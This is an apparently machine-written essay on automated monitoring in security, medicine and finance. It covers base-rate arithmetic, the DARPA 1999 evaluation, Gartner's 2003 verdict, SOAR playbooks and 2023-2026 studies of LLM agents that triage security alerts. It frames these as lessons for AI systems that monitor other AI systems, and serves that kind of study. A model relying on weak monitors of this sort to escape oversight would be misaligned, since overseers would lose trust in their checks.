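# Past forecasts of automated monitoring in security, medicine and finance, and what they imply for AI overseeing AI

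## Monitoring work, false alarms and what an automation forecast claims

Monitoring work means watching a stream of events or records for rare problems and deciding which of them need action. Security analysts look for intruders on a company's network, radiologists look for tumours in X-rays of people who feel well, and bank investigators look for fraud among ordinary payments. Nearly everything they check is harmless. The work is dull and expensive, and a missed problem can do great damage, so people have hoped since the 1980s that machines would take it over. The newest forecasts of automated monitoring concern AI monitors, which check the actions or outputs of other AI systems.

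### Three workplaces

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and handles security alerts. An alert is a machine's signal that an item may be a problem. For example, an employee's account might trigger an alert by logging in from Leeds and then, twenty minutes later, from Lisbon. An analyst has to work out whether somebody stole the password or the employee switched on a privacy tool that routes traffic through Portugal. If it was the privacy tool, the alert was a false alarm, or false positive, which means an alert on a harmless item.

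In a breast screening clinic, radiologists read X-rays of women without symptoms and choose whom to call back for more tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The share of all items that are real problems is called the base rate. A cancer that gets past the clinic is a miss, whether nobody flagged it or software flagged it and a radiologist dismissed the mark.

A bank's software scores each card payment for fraud risk as it arrives. It will usually flag a small purchase at a petrol station followed by three expensive phones within the hour. Alerts like this then need triage, a first sorting into those closed at once and those passed on for closer study. The bank may leave triage to an employee, or it may let the software block the card, text the customer and reopen the account when the customer replies. In the second case the software closes the alert without human review, meaning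 that no employee looks at it.

### The four stages of automation

"AI will do this better than people" and "we will need fewer people" are different forecasts, though they can sound the same. To tell them apart, it helps to separate four stages that automation of monitoring work has to pass through.

The first stage is capability on a test. Researchers run the machine on items whose correct labels they already know, then count the real cases it catches and the false alarms it raises. "Better than people" is a claim about this stage, and a laboratory can often settle it quickly.

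Performance in the field comes next, where the same machine processes messy live data with the real base rate and works beside staff who may not believe its alerts. In security and finance, its opponents also change their methods once they learn what triggers an alert.

At the third stage, the system has permission to close items without human review. That permission depends on law, liability and the employer's willingness to accept the risk, as well as on accuracy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a 1988 proposal for a detector that could respond to intrusions without supervision. The researchers who proposed it recognised that much research remained to be done, and Axelsson wrote that this was still true in 1999.

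The last stage, and the one that most interests employers and employees, is a reduction in human hours. "We will need fewer people" is a claim about this stage, and success at the earlier stages does not guarantee it. A machine may close nine in ten alerts while the number of alerts grows tenfold, which leaves people with as many as before. A hospital may use the time its radiologists save to reduce its waiting list. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, he went directly from a claim about capability to a conclusion about jobs.

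A forecaster can be right about one stage and wrong about another, or wrong about both in opposite directions, for example by underestimating what the machine will do and overestimating how much it will reduce staffing. A forecast that names no stage is therefore impossible to score. Someone who predicts that "AI will transform fraud detection" can claim success if a model tops a benchmark. If banks then hire more investigators, the forecaster can reply that the prediction was never about staffing. A forecast can be checked only if it gives a stage, a date and a quantity to measure, and many confident statements about automation give none of these.

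### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Part of the gap between the test and the field is plain arithmetic. Three numbers go into it. The base rate, b, is the share of items that are real problems. The detection rate, d, is the share of real problems on which the machine raises an alert. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items on which it raises one. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then gives the share of alerts that are real:

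share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the fraction of all items that are real problems and that the machine flags. The denominator adds the fraction that are harmless but flagged by mistake. f is the share of harmless items that the machine flags, though people often misread it as the share of alerts that are false. When harmless items vastly outnumber real problems, even a tiny f produces many false alarms.

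Axelsson first illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Ignoring the base rate, in this case how rare the disease is, when making such a judgement is called the base-rate fallacy.

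Axelsson's intrusion-detection example is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day. Two intrusions happen daily and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million come from intrusions and b is 0.00002. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alerts. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. The table shows the results for three false-alarm rates. The middle row and the lowest figure in the last column come from applying the same formula to cases that Axelsson does not work through.

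| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | The same share, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Even a detector that catches every intrusion can produce mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Suppose a system sees two intrusions and 100,000 harmless events a day. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it raises 102 alerts a day, and 100 of them are false. For two alerts in three to be real, it must wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions helps much less. At that lower false alarm rate, going from 70% to 100% detection raises the share of real alerts only from 58% to 67%.

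A detector set to flag more activity will catch more intrusions but also raise more false alarms, so a designer cannot reduce false alarms just by changing that setting without missing more intrusions. Axelsson doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules, which were thought least prone to false alarms, could achieve a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also did not expect better hardware to help, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

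In the journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how people respond to alerts like the officer's 102 a day, and turned to research on the control rooms of power stations, steel mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. Burglars seem to have known this by 1948, since Axelsson cites advice from that year to get around an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for nothing. Low precision can therefore cause missed detections, because a person who has learned to ignore false alarms will also ignore a real one.

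The inputs are assumptions. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective and wanted to replace them with measurements. A smaller share of alerts would be false at a site with more attacks, or with attacks that leave longer audit trails. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs change considerably. If intrusions were ten times as common, five in six alerts would still be false at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

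### From test scores to hours of work

Laboratories often test detectors on balanced sets, in which half the items are real problems. Suppose they try two detectors on 1,000 intrusions and 1,000 harmless events. Both detectors catch every intrusion, but one has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. The worse detector makes one mistake on average and scores 99.95%, while the better one will almost certainly make none and score 100%. Their scores are nearly equal, yet at Axelsson's site the worse detector would produce a hundred times as many false alarms. Only a test with several hundred thousand harmless items could measure the difference properly. Accuracy on the raw stream is also a poor guide, because a detector that never raises an alert classifies 99.998% of the records correctly.

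If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 102 alerts take 17 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs, while three alerts take half an hour. Nobody was reading a million records a day before the site bought a detector, so even a machine with perfect detection could add two jobs. In screening clinics, people have traditionally read every image, so software that is allowed to set some aside can reduce their hours. But in a SOC, and in much of a bank's fraud department, the alerts that fill the day exist only because a machine generates them.

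The obvious remedy is to permit a second machine to close most of the alerts, but the share of closed items that were harmless is a misleading measure of how well it works. When real problems are this rare, an item without an alert is nearly always harmless, however poor the detector. With 70% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 99.9994% of the records that Axelsson's detector does not flag are harmless, yet it misses six of the day's 20 intrusion records. A vendor's report that almost everything its product closed was harmless therefore shows little about how many real problems it missed. The useful figure is the share of real problems that the product closed by mistake, and measuring it requires someone to check a sample of closed items.

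### The hype cycle and the evidence for it

People discussing whether a new technology will work as promised often use a chart called the hype cycle instead of such figures. Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, first published it in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time. After some event or demonstration draws attention to the technology, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as people are disappointed. As users learn what the technology is good for, expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off at a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve largely by judgement and debate, and they issue new charts every year. The curve has an obvious appeal for anyone selling a product that has just disappointed its buyers, because it shows expectations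 recovering after disappointment.

That reading requires most technologies to complete the curve. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, could find no study that had reviewed Gartner's old charts, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Technologies on the 1995 chart fared very differently. Object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer to mature. In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work, combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption. Many others came into wide use without that cycle of excitement and disappointment. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

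Academic studies of Gartner's hype cycle are narrower and no less critical. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas for power generation), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the method and wanted Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern and reported "incongruences" with what the firm had published. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and acknowledged some benefits of the chart, but still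 called for a mathematical version tested against data.

According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a study of 151 technologies showed that most of them pass through all five stages of the curve, which contradicts the estimate of a fifth. That study is Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen's *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020). Its abstract describes six indices for ranking the technologies on the charts of 2008 to 2017, with augmented reality first and "idea management" tenth, but gives no count of how many completed the curve. The estimate of a fifth is rough, and it depends on which technologies Gartner chose to chart and on what counts as wide adoption, but it is the better figure of the two.

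The curve is therefore weak evidence that a monitoring product in the trough will recover or that one at the peak will crash. The same caution applies to Gartner's harsh verdict on intrusion detection in 2003. In any case, the curve tracks expectations, and a buyer's expectations can rise or fall sharply while detection rates, permissions and staffing stay the same.

### The choice of cases

The cases in the following sections come from security, medicine and finance. Each involves a stream of mostly harmless items, a public promise or forecast about what machines would do with it, and some published evidence of what happened afterwards. Intrusion detection and computer reading of mammograms have records that span several generations of technology. Card fraud and money laundering are useful to compare because the same banks monitor for both. The forecasts about radiologists and auditors include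 dates, which too few forecasts do. AI agents that triage security alerts have a history only from 2023, but they are the most similar to the AI monitors that people now propose.

These cases are well documented but far from a random sample. Spectacular promises attract more study than modest ones, so counting the failures among these cases would overstate how often attempts to automate monitoring fail in general. The cases are better suited to showing *where* forecasts went wrong, so each gets a separate score for capability, field performance, permission to close items and human hours. Where nobody has published the relevant figure, the score is "unknown".

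## Intrusion detection and automated response, 1987 to 2024

Large computers of the 1970s kept audit trails of their users' activity. Security officers were supposed to check these for signs of misuse, but the trails soon grew too long for anyone to read. In a 1980 report for an American government client, the consultant James Anderson proposed that software filter the trails first, so that officers would read and judge only the suspicious parts.

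Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that people who break into a system or abuse it will use it abnormally. A thief with a stolen password may log in at an odd hour, and a snooping employee may try to open many forbidden files. The design therefore uses anomaly detection, in which software keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour, compares every new audit record with it, and raises an alert when the difference is too large.

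One of Denning's tests raises an alert when a measure, such as the number of files a user opens per session, lies more than d standard deviations from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for almost any data, guarantees that at most 1/d² of ordinary values will trigger an alert, or 1 in 16 for d = 4. Axelsson's small site needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 before most of its alerts were real. Guaranteeing that rate would require a d of 316, at which the detector would flag almost nothing. Real data usually produce far fewer false alarms than Chebyshev's limit allows. But users also change jobs, work late and install new programs, and the software has no simple way to tell these changes from an intrusion.

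The main alternative to flagging unusual behaviour is to look for signatures, which are descriptions of the traces that known attacks leave, such as a particular string of bytes in network traffic. Signatures raise fewer false alarms on unusual but innocent behaviour. But someone must discover an attack and write its signature before the software can detect it, and an attacker can often evade detection by changing a detail of the attack. By the late 1990s most commercial products relied on signatures.

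### The 1999 DARPA evaluation

Companies and government agencies were by then buying detectors with little evidence of how well they worked. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test research systems in 1998 and 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round.

The laboratory built a network that imitated the traffic of a small Air Force base. This let it attack the machines without disrupting a real base and share the data without exposing anybody's email. Software simulated programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote computers. Eight research groups received three weeks of this traffic to tune their systems, including one week with labelled attacks, and then two more weeks without labels. Over the five weeks the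 laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Each group returned a list of alerts, and the laboratory counted an alert as correct if it named the right machine and fell during an attack or within about a minute of one. It scored each system only on the kinds of attack it was designed to detect.

The groups entered 18 systems. At no more than ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category of attack detected an average of 72% of undisguised attacks from the previous year's test, but only 19% of new ones. Ten attack types went undetected by all the systems. Some attacks left clear traces in the data, but nobody had written a rule for them. Systems also missed slow network scans because their rules raised alerts only on fast ones. The 1998 round had already shown that systems were weak at detecting new attacks, and the laboratory had designed the 1999 round partly to test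 systems meant to correct this.

Almost all the systems reached their highest detection rate at or below ten false alarms a day, which one security officer could easily handle. Lippmann and colleagues warned against misinterpreting this result, because the simulated traffic was light and fairly steady in composition, and the groups had spent three weeks tuning their systems to it. The laboratory planned to check the false-alarm rates on live traffic.

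In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), a critique mainly of the first round, McHugh found no published evidence that the artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of what McHugh called "crud": malformed data packets, and sudden floods of traffic that come from badly written software but that nobody can distinguish from an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had left these out.

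The volume of test traffic was also strangely low. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four days of the 1998 traffic. The 1999 network carried 411 megabytes a day, or about 38 kilobits per second. By comparison, one building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected for a given mix of traffic, ten a day on the test network would become about 130 a day in that building.

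Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the evaluation's simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found quirks in the simulation that could let an anomaly detector pick out some new attacks for the wrong reasons, with an "artificially low false alarm rate". When they mixed real traffic into the simulated traffic, the five detection methods they tried caught fewer attacks.

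Most of these flaws made the detectors look better than they were. The low false-alarm counts are therefore poor evidence of how many false alarms a buyer would have seen. The weak result on new attacks is more credible, because the systems did badly even under easy conditions.

### Gartner's verdict of June 2003

The industry remained optimistic. In *Identifying Opportunities*, a Stanford eCorner talk dated 23 May 2003, John Thompson, chief executive of the security company Symantec, called intrusion detection the next big opportunity. He conceded that the first products had been very difficult to deploy and manage. Customers, especially in finance, now wanted intrusion prevention systems, which can block suspicious traffic as well as report it.

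Nineteen days later Gartner announced that intrusion detection systems were "a market failure" and would be obsolete by 2005. It advised companies to spend the money on good firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, lists the firm's four complaints, two of them about labour: the systems raised too many false alarms and missed too many attacks, they added to the monitoring burden, responding to incidents was taxing, and they could not keep up with traffic faster than 600 megabits per second.

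Richard Stiennon, the Gartner analyst behind the verdict, expected firewalls to inspect the contents of traffic and block attacks. According to Hulme (2003), in *Gartner*, he also expected organisations to harden their internal systems so successfully that they would no longer need intrusion detection. He thought intrusion prevention was no better and had "also stalled". The verdict drew on Gartner's hype cycle for information security. eWeek's *IDS* reported that the cycle showed intrusion detection "sliding into the trough".

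Vendors were furious. Andre Yee, the chief executive of NFR Security, replied with a mock forecast that the current generation of industry analysts would die out by 2005 because of "excessive false positives and lack of corporate value". He also objected that customers had a use for both detection and prevention and would not remove one to install the other. A year later, *IDS and Gartner* (Sterlicchi, 2004) found vendors working hard to reduce false alarms, an effort they said had begun before Gartner complained. One of them, Enterasys, claimed that combining its network and security products should cut the number of events a person had to review by more than 75%.

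Sterlicchi's interviews also show that customers were reluctant to let software act alone. A manager at Symantec described large banks that feared blocking legitimate traffic during "a million dollar second of processing". NFR's planned prevention product would give each threat a trust score, drop traffic it recognised as a known attack, and let an analyst decide what to do with unfamiliar traffic. Software would therefore be allowed to act alone only in the cases that detectors already handled well.

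Gartner had softened its position within three months. A September 2003 article by Stiennon and two colleagues, which TaoSecurity Blog quoted at length, told companies to "continue to detect intrusions" but not to buy stand-alone network detection systems. It forecast that by 2006 most enterprises would use their firewalls to detect intrusions. Until then, it advised them to buy software that reduced the number of alarms, or to pay an outside firm to monitor them. Chuvakin (2003), in *new tome in Gartner vs IDS saga*, noted that Gartner had dropped its complaint about network speed, and was amused by the new advice that companies needed intrusion detection but not intrusion detection systems. TaoSecurity Blog objected that Gartner was comparing the firewalls of 2006 with the detectors of 2003, as though detectors would not improve too.

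Gartner's 2003 forecast that intrusion detection products would be obsolete by 2005 was right about the direction of change but too early. In July 2019 the firm was still publishing a buyer's guide to them, *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*. In it, Lawson and Watts (2019) rated the products the best network security for detection and performance, while noting that firewalls were absorbing them at the edge of the network. Anyone who took the 2003 forecast to mean that companies would stop watching for intruders was misled. Sceptical forecasts can fail too, and this one failed partly because it treated the decline of a product as the end of a task, when somebody still has to deal with the alerts after detection moves into a firewall.

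### Scripted responses to alerts

In the 2010s vendors began to automate the work that follows an alert. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects an organisation's security tools and runs playbooks, which are procedures that a computer can carry out. Many playbooks only add information to an alert, such as whether an internet address has a bad reputation. Others take action, such as disconnecting a laptop or blocking a sender.

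*The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream*, by the research firm Forrester, gives an example of an automated response. An employee opens a file from a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving access or information). An automated playbook isolates the computer, checks the file against a public malware database and confirms that it is malicious. It then deletes the file, removes the email from everyone's inbox and blocks the sender. Without the playbook, an analyst might perform each step in a different program.

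Vendors promised that SOAR would make responses faster and more consistent with much less manual work, and some even promised an autonomous SOC. Many buyers also hoped to avoid hiring. In *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions*, Lawson and Shoard (2023) called it "incorrect" to treat automation as a chance to hire fewer people or cut staff. They argued that automation makes people more efficient but needs governance and planning. They also reported that automating most of a modern SOC's processes from end to end "remains elusive".

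A playbook is a small piece of software that someone has to maintain. Staff must find a process worth automating, write down its steps, test the script and prepare a way to undo it, because, as Lawson and Shoard put it, automation can "break lots of things, very quickly". Forrester mentions that automatically removing the accounts of people who leave a company could, without human checks, lock out the chief executive. A playbook also controls other tools through their programming interfaces, and it may stop working when another vendor changes one. D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?* (2024) describes teams that discovered in the middle of an incident that a playbook had stopped working. D3 sold SOAR software for years and now sells a replacement, so it has reason to stress the old product's faults, but Gartner's analysts also describe upkeep as continuous and labour-intensive.

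Long playbooks also fit fewer incidents, because each added step requires another condition to hold. Forrester found that security teams struggled to get much value beyond the first five to ten playbooks, most of which only enriched alerts. This may be because the time a playbook saves depends on how often it runs. A playbook that saves ten minutes on each of 50 suspicious emails a day saves more than eight hours of work daily. One that saves half an hour on a monthly incident saves six hours a year, and a single repair to the playbook could take that long. Reports of suspicious email suit automation because they arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day and need the same steps each time. Other security products soon included this function for the same reason, so buyers had less need for a separate product.

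Firms that monitor many customers' networks for a fee used SOAR most widely. Lawson and Shoard found it, or a home-made equivalent, throughout that industry, where a provider can apply what it learns from one client to all the others. Schmidt (2024), in *SOAR*, another Gartner publication, reported that most other companies ran no dedicated automation tool, because development was difficult, the return on investment was poor and their processes were unclear. Schmidt also found that attempts to automate a whole workflow failed more often than attempts to automate single tasks.

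In 2024 Gartner lowered its rating of SOAR's benefit from high to moderate and marked the category "obsolete before plateau", meaning that it expected SOAR to be superseded before reaching the last stage of the hype cycle. Companies with rival products publicised this assessment. *Gartner Says SOAR Is Out* (Wu, 2024) used it to promote AI agents as the successor. According to D3, Google absorbed its SOAR product into a larger security platform and Palo Alto Networks named a successor to its own, but these broader products still carried out responses. Something similar had happened to intrusion detection. Gartner's 2023 guide had already described SOAR as becoming a feature of other tools, and this time the firm's forecast was more accurate.

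### Spam filtering, where software does close items alone

Like network defenders, email providers face opponents who constantly change their methods, yet they let software dispose of nearly all spam. Google said in October 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Checking them by hand at one second each would take about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At that detection rate, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day could still get through.

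At the same false-alarm rate, a spam filter's alerts are far more reliable than an intrusion detector's, because spam is much more common than intrusions. Roughly half of all email is spam, so if a filter catches 99.9% of it and wrongly flags one wanted message in a thousand, 99.9% of the messages it flags are spam. At Axelsson's site, the same false-alarm rate meant that only 2% of alerts were real, even with perfect detection.

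A spam filter's mistakes also do little harm and are often easy to reverse. A wanted message that is wrongly flagged usually goes to a spam folder, where the recipient can find it, whereas a firewall that blocks a bank's payments does immediate damage. Recipients also correct the filter whenever they mark a message as spam or rescue one from the folder, which gives the provider a constant supply of new, free labels. A SOC has no comparable source, because it usually gets no notice when a detector misses an intruder.

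### Jobs for security analysts

The number of security analysts did not fall as this automation spread. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 75,000 information security analysts in 2012, when it first reported them separately, and about 183,000 in 2024. It had projected 37% growth from 2012 to 2022, but the number grew by about 125% in that period. It projects a further 29% growth from 2024 to 2034.

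The category also includes people who plan defences and never handle an alert. By 2024, organisations had far more systems to protect and more attacks to deal with, so they might have needed even more analysts without automation. The figures don't measure how many hours the tools saved on each alert, but any savings were not large enough, given the growth in work, to shrink the occupation.

| Stage | Intrusion detection | SOAR | Spam filtering |
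|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Good on known attacks, poor on new ones | Unknown: no comparable public test | High, judging by field results |
| Performance in the field | Useful, but with many false alarms; share of intrusions missed unknown | Good on a few frequent tasks, with costly upkeep | Very high by Google's count |
| Permission to close items without human review | Partial: mostly blocking of known attacks | Partial: narrow playbooks | Yes, for nearly all spam |
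| Fewer human hours | No fall in analyst jobs; hours per alert unknown | No fall in analyst jobs; hours per alert unknown | Yes, for the people who receive email |

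## AI agents that triage security alerts, 2023 to 2026

SOAR playbooks are little help when an alert needs a step that nobody foresaw. Large language models could help in these cases because they can read an alert and choose the next step themselves. In March 2023 Microsoft announced Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents and answers analysts' questions but leaves the investigation to them. Other vendors soon began to sell AI agents that investigate alerts and propose a verdict.

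### What an agent does with one alert

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for the security operations center (SOC) of a large university. Suppose a campus computer triggers an alert by contacting a suspicious internet address. The agent first reads the ticket and picks out the addresses and the time. It checks outside threat-intelligence services for links between the external address and attacks, then searches the university's logs for the internal address that made the connection. Because the network assigns internal addresses temporarily, the agent looks up which device held the address at that moment, and then who registered the device.

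After each result, the language model identifies what information is still missing and calls another tool, a pattern known as ReAct. When it has enough information, it drafts a report with a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious), a recommended action and the supporting evidence. An analyst doing the same work by hand copies values between browser tabs and spends little of the total time on the final judgement.

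The last step is to close the alert or escalate it to someone for closer study. At the university, a person always made that decision, and the agent's tools could only read data, so a failed investigation wasted time but changed nothing on the network. Some commercial agents close alerts themselves.

### Microsoft's comparison of 2024

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) was the first large study of language models in working SOCs. It compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, using about 95,500 incidents from March to August 2024. Bono, Grana and Xu measured the time from when an analyst opened each incident to when someone marked it resolved. They subtracted the change in this time at non-adopters from the change at adopters, to cancel out any general change in the difficulty of incidents.

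Copilot adopters were 3% slower in the first month after adoption and 13% faster in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. By the third month they were 30% faster, which was just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049). Most alternative calculations gave similar estimates with slightly weaker significance. When the researchers removed one data filter, the estimate fell to 23% and was no longer significant even by a looser standard.

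Bono and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, acknowledge the study's main weakness, which is that organisations chose whether to buy Copilot. A SOC might buy it because its budget has just grown, and the same budget could also pay for more analysts and training. Organisations that expect to gain the most are also the most likely to buy, so the result would overstate the benefit to others even if Copilot caused all of the measured improvement. They cite a laboratory experiment on security incidents that found a 23% reduction in time, which makes some real effect plausible.

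The study also measured only speed, so its data would not show when an analyst resolved an incident quickly by trusting a wrong summary.

### Fieldwork in a university SOC

In a study by Banstola and colleagues, two doctoral students worked as junior analysts in the university's security operations center for about 14 months and built an AI agent while handling ordinary tickets. In the last four months, they invited experienced analysts to use it. The results come from 108 tickets that six analysts chose to give the agent, and three of the six handled 100 of these.

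At first, the analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in more than four weeks, because they did not trust its written account of what the outside services had returned. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source, which the language model could not have invented. In the final four weeks, the analysts used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots seem to have contributed a great deal to this increase, though the researchers made other changes in the same period.

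Analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 91% of the closing reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% of cases and its recommended action in 69%. Most disagreements arose because the agent was too cautious. It called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tool for making a private computer reachable from the internet, which looks alarming in general but is ordinary on a campus full of students with their own devices. The agent lacked the local base rate, which the analysts knew from experience.

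In seven cases the agent classified an alert as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear error by the agent and the rest debatable. The figures also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. A missed attack would most likely be among those 38, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets. The agent may have been right every time, or analysts may have stopped looking once it had reassured them. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its advice.

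The estimated time saving of 30 to 50% for the three heaviest users is uncertain because no system recorded how long tickets took by hand, so the baseline relies on the analysts' memory. One analyst had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket and closed tickets with the agent in a median of 7.6 minutes. Another had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and took 20.6 minutes with the agent. That could be a saving or a loss, depending on which tickets the analyst chose. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. One of the heaviest users spent the time saved on deeper analysis instead of working shorter hours.

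### The ALERT-BENCH test

The university study could not measure missed attacks because nobody knew which alerts came from real attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a test with known answers. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a real security product to produce alerts, then gave agents one alert at a time to dismiss or escalate, along with tools to search the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from an attack.

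The first test covered five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then answered, did best. The worst generated questions to check its answer before finalizing it, and used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest.

Judging by records of the investigations, the agents dismissed attacks because they took an empty search to mean that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. The ReAct design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30% when at least one search returned something. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. In its review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.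 The evidence was usually available, since 88% of the attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five designs.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. In one example, the alert was for a successful login to an email account. The first agent found seven logins in three minutes from one address and classified them as an attack with 95% confidence. A second agent, which received the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, objected that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent, the judge, agreed and closed the alert. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search has been thorough enough.

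AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people. The independent challenge reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. All 31 times the judge overruled the first agent, it cancelled a false alarm. In a smaller trial on 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system, with five false alarms instead of one. The fall in misses therefore came from how the first agent investigated. It was instructed to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence, and AIDA searched about twice as often before closing an alert as before escalating one. The researchers had also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario.

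The test was easier than a live network in other ways. The logs came from a test network with simulated users, like the DARPA data of 1999. Two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. On a real website, broken links and badly written programs set off such rules constantly. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, though five is too few to support a firm conclusion.

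Attacks were also far more common in the test than in live use. They made up 18% of alerts in the main sample, whereas a busy SOC may handle tens of thousands of alerts a day with hardly any confirmed break-ins. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If its error rates stayed the same in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, it would escalate about 127 a day, and only one in 13 of those would come from an attack. It would dismiss a real alert about every three days, although an intruder usually sets off several and the agent might catch another. Even so, people would have 127 alerts to read each day instead of 10,000. This would cost about $1,100 a day at the price Tsegai and colleagues paid. The test cannot show whether the error rates would hold in live use.

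Results on a second scenario from the same collection are somewhat reassuring. Only 20 of its 337 alerts (6%) were attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and AIDA caught 19 of them with two false alarms. The poor results of the common designs may partly reflect the choice of model. GPT-4.1 was already old in 2026, and Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's score when running AIDA. These simple designs might miss far fewer attacks with a leading model of late 2026.

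### Vendor claims and production use

Anton Chuvakin, who wrote about Gartner's reversal on intrusion detection in 2003, is now a security adviser at Google Cloud. In 2026 he and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of the firm Aunoo AI, published a report on how companies use AI in their security operations centres (SOCs). They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews with security managers and engineers, and comments from online forums. According to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, they found that most use was shallow. They used the term "pilot purgatory" for companies that tried an agent, let it summarise alerts and gather evidence, but kept people in charge of decisions and went no further.

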